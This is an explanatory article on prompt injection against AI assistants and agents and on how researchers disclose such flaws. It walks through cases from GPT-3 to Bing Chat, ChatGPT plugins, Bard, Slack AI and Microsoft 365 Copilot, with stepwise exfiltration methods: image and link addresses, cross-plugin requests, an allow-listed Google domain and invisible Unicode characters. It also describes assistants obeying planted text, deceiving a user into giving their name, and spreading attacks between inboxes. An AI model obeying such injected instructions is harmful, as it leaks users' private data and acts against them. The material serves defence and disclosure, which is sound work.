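# Data theft and unauthorised actions through AI agents: what security researchers have shown, and how they disclose it

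## How an AI assistant with tools is turned against its user, and how flaws are reported

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a company's files. Since 2022, security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can turn AI assistants against their users with text alone. The attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document. The assistant reads them while working, then passes private data to the attacker or does something its user never asked for. This technique is called prompt injection, and its best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025.

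Researchers who find such flaws mostly report them the way they would report flaws in ordinary software. They tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This process relies on someone being able to fix the flaw permanently, which is difficult with AI assistants.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In an agent, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this as a single continuous stream, which the software divides with tags that mark each part as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning.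 Developers intend the model to use these tags to decide which text takes priority, so that it puts the developer's instructions above the user's and treats text from a tool as information rather than as instructions.

To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a mailbox search for messages from the bank. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces its next output. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user instead of another tool call. The software normally executes these calls with the user's own permissions, so an assistant with access to someone's mailbox can open whatever that person can open. The mail server receives a valid request from the owner's account and cannot detect whether the owner intended it.

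An AI agent with tools can be what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program with authority that someone without that authority can misuse. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler held authority from two sources, its home directory and its user, and had "no way to keep them apart". Similarly, an agent acts with its user's authority, but anyone whose text reaches its context can influence what it does.

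### Why the model does not separate instructions from data

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent, because they only ever predict the next token. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw, whereas Hardy's compiler could in principle be fixed. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the missing separation into the architecture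 of models, because an ordinary model converts a word into the same internal numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document.

The tags should help, and Ye and colleagues measured how much. They trained classifiers on the internal states of four open-weight models, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers then tagged text written in the style of a user as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from the user, which showed that style had outweighed the tag. In a further test, an agent summarised web pages containing a planted command to upload a secret file. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the model's internal representation of the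 command was least like that of user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it was most like it. The four models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

Training makes models harder to fool, but it is unclear what they learn from it. When Ye and colleagues tried a standard planted command on several models from 2025, it worked at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one. When they added a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not where text comes from. More recent results look much better for the defence. Willison (2026) reports a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's coding agent when it ran the company's newest models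 and an automatic check on risky actions. Willison still advises against exposing an agent to data or tools that could do serious harm, because these failed attempts don't guarantee that a cleverer one would also fail.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the person typing to the assistant, usually to get round its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into something the assistant will retrieve, and the user is the victim. One poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant opens it. Neither form is quite the same as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop its safety rules. Willison complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking dismiss the problem as chatbots saying embarrassing things.

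### One email and one picture

In an invented example, Anna keeps the books of a small firm and uses an assistant that can search and read her mailbox. A stranger emails her what looks like an ordinary enquiry about an invoice. The email also contains a few sentences meant for the assistant, which Anna never sees because they are in white text on a white background. They contain instructions to find the firm's latest bank balance and to end the assistant's next answer with an image whose web address ends in that figure.

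In the morning Anna asks for a summary of her unread mail. The model writes a tool call, the software fetches the messages, and the stranger's sentences enter the context with them. If the model treats those sentences as part of its task, it writes a second tool call to search for messages from the bank. The software runs the search because Anna is allowed to search her own mailbox, and the balance of £48,200 enters the context too. The model then writes a good summary, followed by one line in Markdown, the simple notation that chat programs use for headings, links and pictures. That line inserts an image from the attacker's web address, with 48200 at the end of the address.

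The attacker receives nothing until Anna's browser loads the image. Her chat window is a web page, and browsers automatically request each image on a page from the server at the image's address. The attacker's server replies with a transparent dot, so Anna sees her summary and notices nothing. Like nearly every web server, the attacker's server also logs the addresses that browsers request, and the log now has a line ending in 48200.

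It is hard to say which component failed, because each performed a routine operation. The model wrote text, the software ran a search that Anna was allowed to run, and the browser loaded a picture.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it, and an exit channel is any route by which data can leave. Besides the image address, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists links and requests that a tool makes to a web service. Unlike an image, a link sends data only if Anna clicks it. If the assistant could send email, the attacker could have it forward the balance without using an image.

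A website can close the image route with a Content Security Policy, a rule sent to the browser with the page that lists the addresses from which it may load images and other material. If the assistant's maker permits only its own image server, Anna's browser never sends the request to the attacker's address, even though the model has followed the stranger's instructions. The policy does not block a link that Anna clicks herself, or mail that the assistant sends from the vendor's servers. A list of the only permitted addresses or actions is called an allow-list, and Willison (2026) warns that finding addresses nobody can use to carry data out is tricky. A single permitted site reopens the route if it stores what it receives where outsiders can read it.

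Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", meaning that one agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Anna's assistant has all three. Removing any one of them stops this attack, but the drawbacks differ greatly depending on which is removed.

Taking away the private data means that the software gives the model only the stranger's message, with no other mail and no search tool. The hostile sentences still arrive and the picture may even load, but the model has no balance to put in the address. Anna can no longer ask questions across her mailbox. Taking away the untrusted content means that the assistant reads only mail written inside the firm, so the stranger's sentences never reach the model. This is impractical for someone who deals with customers, and colleagues forward outside mail in any case. Closing the exits means blocking outside images,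 links, outgoing messages and web requests. The model may then still find the balance and write out the whole address, but nothing is sent. Willison considers this generally the easiest part to remove, and vendors have usually made their repairs here. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the task often determines which part has to stay. Anna's task is reading outside mail, so one of the other two parts has to be removed.

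The trifecta describes data theft, and blocking the ways data can leave does less to stop an attacker who wants the assistant to take an action. To make the assistant delete Anna's mail, an attacker needs only hostile text and a tool that deletes. David C's advice, which also covers this case, is that designers should assume that anyone who writes text the assistant reads can use its tools, and should limit those tools in ordinary software outside the model. While an assistant is processing a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger.

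### How researchers report a flaw

A researcher who finds the trick in a test mailbox before a thief does usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), reporting the flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

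The private report describes the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and the harm it could do. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then triages the report, checking that it is accurate and deciding how urgent it is. Prompt injection complicates this check. Brodt and colleagues note that an SQL injection gives the same result every time, but an attack on a language model may not. A vendor that tries the researcher's attack email once and sees a harmless summary can therefore wrongly conclude that there is no flaw. The vendor may also accept that the attack works but decline to treat it as a vulnerability.

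Vendors commonly use CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, to judge how urgent a flaw is. The score is higher when an attacker can strike over the internet, needs no account and no help from the victim, and could do serious damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

Then the vendor develops and tests a fix. In Anna's case that might be a stricter Content Security Policy, further training of the model, or both. The flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a number, which scanners and security teams use to track it. Some large vendors, such as Microsoft, can assign these identifiers to flaws in their own products. The CVE system is under strain. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a count of 100,222 by 13 November 2026, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025 on a slightly different count, and names AI-assisted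 bug hunting as the main cause of the increase. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of these flaws, so Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, tells security teams to consider evidence of exploitation and what their own systems expose, as well as the severity score.

The vendor announces the flaw in an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, who is affected and what they should do. The researcher publishes a fuller technical account, usually at the same time or soon after. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope, the researcher may also be paid, often well before publication. The order of these last steps varies a good deal.

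### What the 90 days are for

The agreed period has for years been 90 days, largely because of the example set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had earlier let vendors choose the date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A deadline gives the vendor time to repair the flaw before attackers can read about it, and a reason not to put the work off. Delay matters because attackers often find the same flaws on their own. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5 per cent of the flaws the team reported.

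Willis (2025), of the same team, describes a "90+30" rule, which gives users 30 further days to adopt a patch that arrives on time. The reason for the extra days, according to remarks quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, is that a flaw in installed software remains open for a user until that user installs the update. The interval between a fix and its installation is called the patch gap.

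AI has weakened the case for both periods. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and that several parties are more likely to find the same flaw. Since 13 November 2026 Project Zero has therefore published flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a similar cut for flaws that the company reports to others, who from January 2027 will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

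Anna's assistant, though, runs on its vendor's servers. CERT/CC points out that a cloud provider can be both the vendor that writes the fix and the deployer that puts it into use. When the vendor tightens the Content Security Policy, Anna's browser receives the new rule the next time she loads the page, so there is hardly any patch gap. But she also gets no update notice and has no version number to check. Silvanovich concedes that even Project Zero has trouble telling whether a flaw is fixed when the code is neither public nor shipped to users. An outside researcher can repeat the attack, but an attack on a language model can fail by chance even when the flaw remains.

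For a long time such repairs left no public record either. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) describes a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw only if customers or others in the industry had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue specially tagged CVEs for cloud flaws that need no customer action, but only for critical ones. The CVE programme's newer rules say that all numbering authorities "should" do the same for flaws that could cause significant harm, but do not require it. A fix on the server protects Anna's firm from the next hostile email, but it does not recover a bank balance already stolen, and without an advisory or a CVE the firm has no reason to look for an earlier attack.

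## First demonstrations and the plugin period, 2022 to 2023

The first known report of prompt injection concerned a language model with no tools and no access to anyone's data. On 3 May 2022 Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, emailed OpenAI about GPT-3, then its leading language model. Cefalu had been testing the model's ability to sort text into categories and had found that instructions inside the text could override the task. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. It then kept the matter private, and its timeline lists no fix.

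The flaw became public four months later, on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter from experiments with GPT-3. Goodside had asked the model to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to drop the translation and print a silly phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but GPT-3 printed the phrase again.

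Preamble released its own report on 22 September. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), Cefalu explained that the attack was already in the news and that people had begun to use it in the wild. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits Cefalu with the first private report and Goodside with making the flaw public. Keeping the flaw secret had probably achieved little, since the attack needed no code or special access and anyone using GPT-3 could have found it by accident.

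### The name and the fix it suggested

A day after Goodside's post, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He pointed out that developers were already selling software that joined a customer's text to a prewritten prompt and sent the result to GPT-3. He considered the name obvious because programmers had made the same mistake with databases, where it is called SQL injection.

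At that stage these attacks mostly caused embarrassment. Willison showed that an attacker could make GPT-3 print the developer's prompt, which some start-ups might regard as a trade secret. On 15 September a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to repeat its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

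Willison also drew a possible fix from the comparison with SQL injection. He hoped OpenAI would let developers send instructions and data separately, as parameterised queries do, but said he had no idea whether a language model could work that way. A reader, Niel Thiart, replied that one of OpenAI's editing models already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, and that text in the input field could still take over the model.

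Other proposals failed within days. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, in a format that programs use for data. Brian Mastenbrook got around this with text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of another. Some people suggested using a second model to check for attacks, so Marco Buono wrote an input that also contained a message for the checker. The checker reported that no injection had taken place.

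By 16 September, Willison's amusement had turned to "genuine concern" because SQL injection had a reliable remedy and prompt injection did not (*I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, 2022). In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post that the hoped-for separation of instructions from data was extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with current models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later made a similar argument.

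### Greshake and colleagues turn the user into the victim

In all these cases the attacker sent messages directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attacks in which the user is the victim. They first released the paper in February 2023, as chatbots were starting to search the web, and later extended it to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection and argued that once a model retrieves outside material, an attacker no longer needs access to the victim's chat.

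The attacker can plant text on a website and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail, or trick a user into pasting it. The text can be very short because it can tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. In one experiment, a comment hidden in a mock Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein told the model to do this.

The researchers tested three systems. The first was a mock assistant they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. These tools returned only prepared material, so nothing reached a real person or website. The second was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which they attacked through a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. They hid instructions in a web page's code, where a visitor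 would not see them, and kept the page on their own computer. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type.

In the data theft test on Bing Chat, hidden text told the chatbot to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not explain how. A researcher playing the user began by asking about the weather and mentioned working as a journalist. Bing Chat asked what the journalist wrote about and whether it was under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link containing a code based on that name and urged the user to click. The attacker had to supply only the goal, but the attack still depended on deceiving the victim into volunteering the information and following a strange link.

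The results on the mock assistant were more serious. One planted email made it look through the address book and forward the same email to the user's contacts, whose assistants could then do the same, spreading the attack like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attacker's text in its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation and it read the notes again. A third attack made it fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker's server.

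Some attacks changed an assistant's output instead of stealing data. Researchers could make Bing Chat deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or leave The New York Times out of its answers and then search for evidence against the newspaper. The Copilot attack was the weakest. Instructions in a software package could influence the code Copilot suggested, but they worked far less well inside larger programs.

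Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same words got through when they came from a web page. Microsoft seems to have been filtering only what users typed.

The paper gives no success rates, because the researchers thought they would be hard to measure in long, changing conversations. They report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required. This is good evidence that the attacks were easy to write, but it does not show how often they would have worked on real users.

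The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and planted nothing on public pages. They called it a "grey area" whether they had discovered a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer language models. They published all their attack prompts even though no effective defence existed. They argued that users and other researchers needed to know about the risk because a clean fix was unlikely to come soon and companies were adding these models to products very quickly.

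### Pictures that carry data out

The journalist in the Bing Chat test had to click a link, but in late March 2023 Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found an attack that needed no click. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a user copying text from a website, where a script adds instructions to the copied text. The user pastes it all into ChatGPT without reading it. ChatGPT then ends its answer with a transparent one-pixel image whose address carries data from the chat to the attacker's server, as in Anna's case.

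The instructions could also tell ChatGPT to add such an image to every later answer, each carrying the user's latest message, so a single paste could expose the rest of the conversation.

Samoilenko acknowledged the attack's limits. ChatGPT's output varied, so the same text sometimes failed. A user's earlier prompts or some code were easy to extract, but passwords were very difficult. If the service was slow, the victim might see the odd address appear letter by letter. Samoilenko described the attack as a combination of tricks, not as exploiting a vulnerability, and agreed that users are responsible for what they paste, but still urged OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from displaying images in its answers. Willison (2023) brought the finding to a wider audience on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*.

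Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found the same problem a few days after Samoilenko. The two worked independently, as SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* also reports. Rehberger was more worried about plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services. The WebPilot plugin, for instance, could fetch a web page, so the attacker no longer needed anyone to paste anything.

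Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) demonstrates data theft with a web page that the user asks ChatGPT to read. Text on the page makes ChatGPT summarise the earlier conversation and put the summary into an image address. The stolen text included a password-like phrase the user had typed earlier. ChatGPT with plugins thus had all three parts of what Willison later called the lethal trifecta.

### One plugin triggers another

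In the same post, a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through the travel company Expedia's plugin, although the user had only asked ChatGPT to read the page. Rehberger compared this to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send commands to another system that trusts the browser. He called the new version cross-plugin request forgery.

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more power. Zapier, a service that connects other applications, offered one that could read a user's email and files once the user had granted it permission. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the attack:

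1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page, and WebPilot fetches it.
2. Text on the page tells ChatGPT to find the user's latest email, which it does through Zapier.
3. ChatGPT summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to a web address belonging to the attacker.
4. ChatGPT asks WebPilot to open that address, and the summary arrives at the attacker's server.

The plugin that had brought in the hostile text also sent out the stolen data without using an image, so banning images would not have prevented the theft. Rehberger identified ChatGPT as a confused deputy because Zapier received what looked like the user's own request.

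Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. Rehberger had at first shown only a screenshot, but the later explanation included the planted text and Zapier's fix. Zapier now required the user to confirm such actions while logged in. Without the login, the attacker's text could have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that instructions hidden in PDF files could trigger other plugins as well.

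Zapier's fix protected only Zapier's users. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counts 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard that lets users authorise one service to act for them in another. Rehberger sampled a few of these and found more that a web page could misuse. The worst was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A hostile page could use it to make all of a user's private code repositories public.

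By then, OpenAI had published a rule that it would reject plugins that took actions without the user's confirmation. Rehberger credited the company for the rule but thought its reviewers were not enforcing it. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times about these problems and received little response, and some plugin developers did not answer their email. He argued that OpenAI should build the confirmation into ChatGPT so that safety would not depend on hundreds of separate developers.

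Some plugin reports did go through the usual process. Salt Labs, a security research team, reported flaws in ChatGPT and several plugins in July and September 2023, including one that could give an attacker access to a victim's private GitHub repositories without the victim clicking anything. Salt Labs published its findings in full after the flaws were fixed, according to SC Magazine's *ChatGPT 0 click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*.

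### How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI responded

Rehberger reported the image problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI a day later. The two flaws were almost the same, so the companies can be compared more directly than usual.

In Microsoft's case the target was Bing Chat. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* shows that a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make the chatbot pick out a secret elsewhere on that page and send it away in an image address. The planted text told Bing Chat to wait for two more exchanges before doing so, which made it harder for the user to connect the leak with the page. On 15 June, 68 days after the report, Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the problem. (In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written in 2026, he puts the fix in May, but the 2023 post has the exact date.)

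Microsoft had added a Content Security Policy that allowed images from only four Bing addresses. Rehberger repeated the earlier attacks, and they failed. Anyone can also read such a policy to see what it permits.

Other vendors also treated the image problem as a security flaw. Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* records a second Microsoft fix and notes that Anthropic had fixed the same flaw in its chatbot, Claude. Google accepted a similar report about one of its developer tools in 22 minutes, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*.

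Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, was a harder target because it already had a Content Security Policy. In September 2023 Google gave Bard extensions that could read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger, working with Greshake and Joseph Thacker, planted instructions in a Google Doc. An attacker could share such a document with a victim without asking, and the instructions would take effect when the victim used Bard to read it.

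Bard followed the instructions and wrote the image address, but the policy blocked images from Rehberger's server. The policy allowed images from any address ending in google.com, and Google's Apps Script service lets anyone write small programs and host them on such an address. Rehberger wrote one that saved any data sent with an image request to a Google Doc. The browser loaded the image because the address belonged to Google, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

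The document in the demonstration extracted the first 20 words of the user's conversation, but no email or files. Rehberger also needed ten attempts to get the wording right. Still, in *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison considered such an attack inevitable once a product combines private data with untrusted text. Singh, writing for the bug bounty company HackerOne, uses the demonstration as a real-world example of indirect prompt injection.

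Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September. A month later he asked for an update because he wanted to show the attack at a conference. Google confirmed that the flaw was fixed and agreed to the demonstration. Google had not changed the policy, and Bard still displayed images. Rehberger guessed that the company now filtered out image addresses with data in them, but he could not see how. Google acted faster than Microsoft had, but its fix was harder for outsiders to check.

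Rehberger reported the flaw to OpenAI by email because, by his account, the company had no bug bounty at the time. He warned that plugins would soon allow an attacker to exploit it remotely. OpenAI at first replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the formal decision as "won't fix".

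OpenAI's position had some merit. ChatGPT was displaying images as designed, and in Samoilenko's version the victim had to paste in the attacker's text. Plugins undermined this defence within weeks, because the attacker's text could now come from a web page that the user had asked ChatGPT to summarise, which is not a careless request. Rehberger, on Embrace the Red, rated the flaw as high on the CVSS scale, and three other vendors had thought it worth fixing.

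Waiting also made the repair harder. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* argues that a fix would have been simple and taken little work in April, but that more and more plugins had since begun relying on ChatGPT loading images from anywhere. The post also shows how custom instructions, a setting for standing requests to ChatGPT, could make the leak persistent if an attacker's text got into them.

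In November Rehberger tried again with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user could set up and share. His GPT played noughts and crosses while sending the player's conversation to an outside server. The attack needed no injection, because the attacker had written the assistant's instructions. He reported it on 13 November, and OpenAI closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* quotes him as saying that two further messages went unanswered, so he published.

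OpenAI acted in December, more than eight months after the first report. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains the new check, which Rehberger noticed a day after he had stolen a volunteer's chat in a live demonstration. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page now sent the image's address to OpenAI's server, and it did not load the image if the server flagged the address as unsafe.

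Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all outside images. The check kept images from other sites working, but nobody outside the company knew its criteria. It rejected the long addresses that Rehberger had used to steal whole conversations but accepted some short ones on his server. He made a separate image address for each letter and digit, and 9 of the 36 loaded. By having ChatGPT request one image per letter, he sent out the word "hi".

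That method steals data very slowly, and OpenAI could have spotted the pattern in its logs. A bigger gap was that each version of ChatGPT had to run the check itself. The iPhone app did not yet do so, so its users were still exposed to the original attack. Rehberger suggested moving the check to the server, where it would cover every version, and limiting the number of images in an answer.

At the end of 2023 these attacks were still simple. The ones Brodt and colleagues reviewed from that year had at most three stages: getting the text in, overriding the model's instructions and causing the harm. None lasted beyond one conversation or spread to other users, although Greshake's team had shown both on its mock assistant. In September 2022, a successful injection had made GPT-3 print a silly phrase. By the end of 2023, the same weakness could expose email, private code and chat histories, mainly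 because vendors had connected their models to private data and given them ways to send it out.

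## Workplace assistants, hidden text and altered memory in 2024

In most of the 2023 attacks, the victim had to bring the hostile text to the assistant by pasting it or asking about a particular web page. That changed when vendors gave assistants a search function over a company's mail, chat and files. When an employee asks a question, the software retrieves stored messages and documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker then only has to leave text somewhere the search covers and word it to match a likely question. The search also brings in private material, including some the attacker did not know existed.

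### A public message and a private key in Slack AI

Slack is a workplace chat service that sorts messages into channels. Any member of a company's workspace can read its public channels, but only members of a private channel can read its messages. Slack AI, an added feature, uses messages from both kinds of channel to answer users' questions. It searched the private channels a user belonged to and every public channel, including ones the user had never joined.

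PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* shows how an attacker could exploit this. A developer keeps an API key (a password that one program uses to identify itself to another) in a private channel. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but cannot see that channel, so they open a public channel with no other members and post one message there. The message mentions the key by name, so a search for the key is likely to find the message. The message also contains instructions for the model to answer with an error notice and a link for logging in again, with the key included in the link's address.

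When the developer later asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both messages, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The developer sees what looks like a login problem and clicks the link, which sends the key to the attacker's server. The attacker doesn't need access to the private channel, because Slack AI reads it with the developer's permissions.

The attack was also hard to trace. Slack AI normally cites the messages behind an answer, but in this test it cited only the developer's message, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, a planted message added a phishing link to a summary of a manager's posts. This time Slack AI cited the planted message, so PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random.

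PromptArmor, a security company, reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack asked questions on each of the next two days, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that any member of a workspace can search its public channels and called this "intended behavior."

That was correct for public channels, but the stolen key was in a private one. Slack seems to have checked whether the user was allowed to see the attacker's message, but overlooked what the message made the model do with other data. The report may have been hard to understand, as Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, called the attack "a little hard to follow".

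PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, six days after reporting the problem to Slack, so that customers could turn off the riskiest settings. It was particularly worried about a change Slack had made on the day it received the report, when Slack AI began to search uploaded files and connected Google Drive accounts as well as messages. An outsider without a Slack account might now be able to plant hostile text in the search results by hiding it in a PDF that an employee downloads and then uploads to Slack. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work, but it had finished its tests before the change.

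Slack patched the flaw on the day of publication. The next day, Slack (2024) said that under very limited circumstances someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The statement does not mention the report of 14 August or explain what the patch changed, so customers could not tell whether Slack had restricted the links, the search or something else.

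The attack needed a click, but link previews in some chat systems can leak data without one. Slack and Discord, another chat service, can automatically fetch a posted link to show a preview of the page. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that if a chatbot posts a link with private data in the address, the preview request delivers that data. Developers can switch off previews for messages their programs post to Slack, as Rehberger recommended.

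### Four steps through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Four days after PromptArmor's publication, Rehberger presented an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot* sets out how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an email or shares a document containing hidden instructions, and the user asks Copilot about it.
2. The instructions tell Copilot to search for other messages. Copilot does so without asking the user, which brings private data into the context.
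3. Copilot converts that data into invisible characters and adds them to a web address belonging to the attacker.
4. Copilot shows the address as an ordinary-looking link, and a click sends the data to the attacker's server.

In his demonstrations, Rehberger stole sales figures and the one-time codes Slack sends to confirm a login. An attacker could also make the instructions take effect only for a particular employee.

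The second step made the attack far more serious than a misleading summary, because Copilot would fetch valuable messages even if they were not in or near the hostile email. The last two steps worked around an earlier fix. Microsoft had closed the image route in Bing Chat in 2023, so Rehberger needed a link that a user would be willing to click.

People might not click a link that visibly contained a company's sales figures, so Rehberger hid the figures with a technique he named ASCII smuggling. It uses a block of "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. These tag characters mirror the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Most programs don't display them, but many language models can read them, probably because their training data contained some.

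Goodside, who had made prompt injection public in 2022, discovered that invisible characters could hide instructions. In his example, a user pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT that also contained an invisible request for a picture, and ChatGPT made the picture. Embrace the Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* points out that models can write these characters as well as read them, so the characters can also hide data being sent out. They could also make human approval ineffective, since a person who checks a text before forwarding it cannot see everything in it. For the Copilot attack, Rehberger included a worked example in the planted text to show the model how to convert data into invisible characters.

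Rehberger first reported only one part of the attack, the invisible characters, on 17 January 2024. Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He objected that the characters would matter more when combined with other flaws, but got no answer. On 10 February he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, and Microsoft opened a case three days later.

In April Rehberger planned to present the attack at a conference, but he dropped it from his talk when Microsoft asked for time until the end of May. By July his demonstration no longer worked. Microsoft reviewed a draft of his post and did not object, and he published it on 24 August, more than six months after reporting the complete attack.

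Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying tag characters, stop running searches without the user's approval and preferably stop showing clickable links. Links had disappeared from Copilot's answers some months earlier. Microsoft did not reply when he asked how it had fixed the flaw, so he could not tell which of his other recommendations it had followed. Prompt injection still worked on Copilot.

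### Invisible characters since 2024

Some vendors later filtered out the tag characters, but Unicode has other invisible characters. Embrace the Red's *Sneaky Bits*, a follow-up from 2025, shows that any two of them can encode any text, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Models decode this less reliably than tags, though they do better if they can run code.

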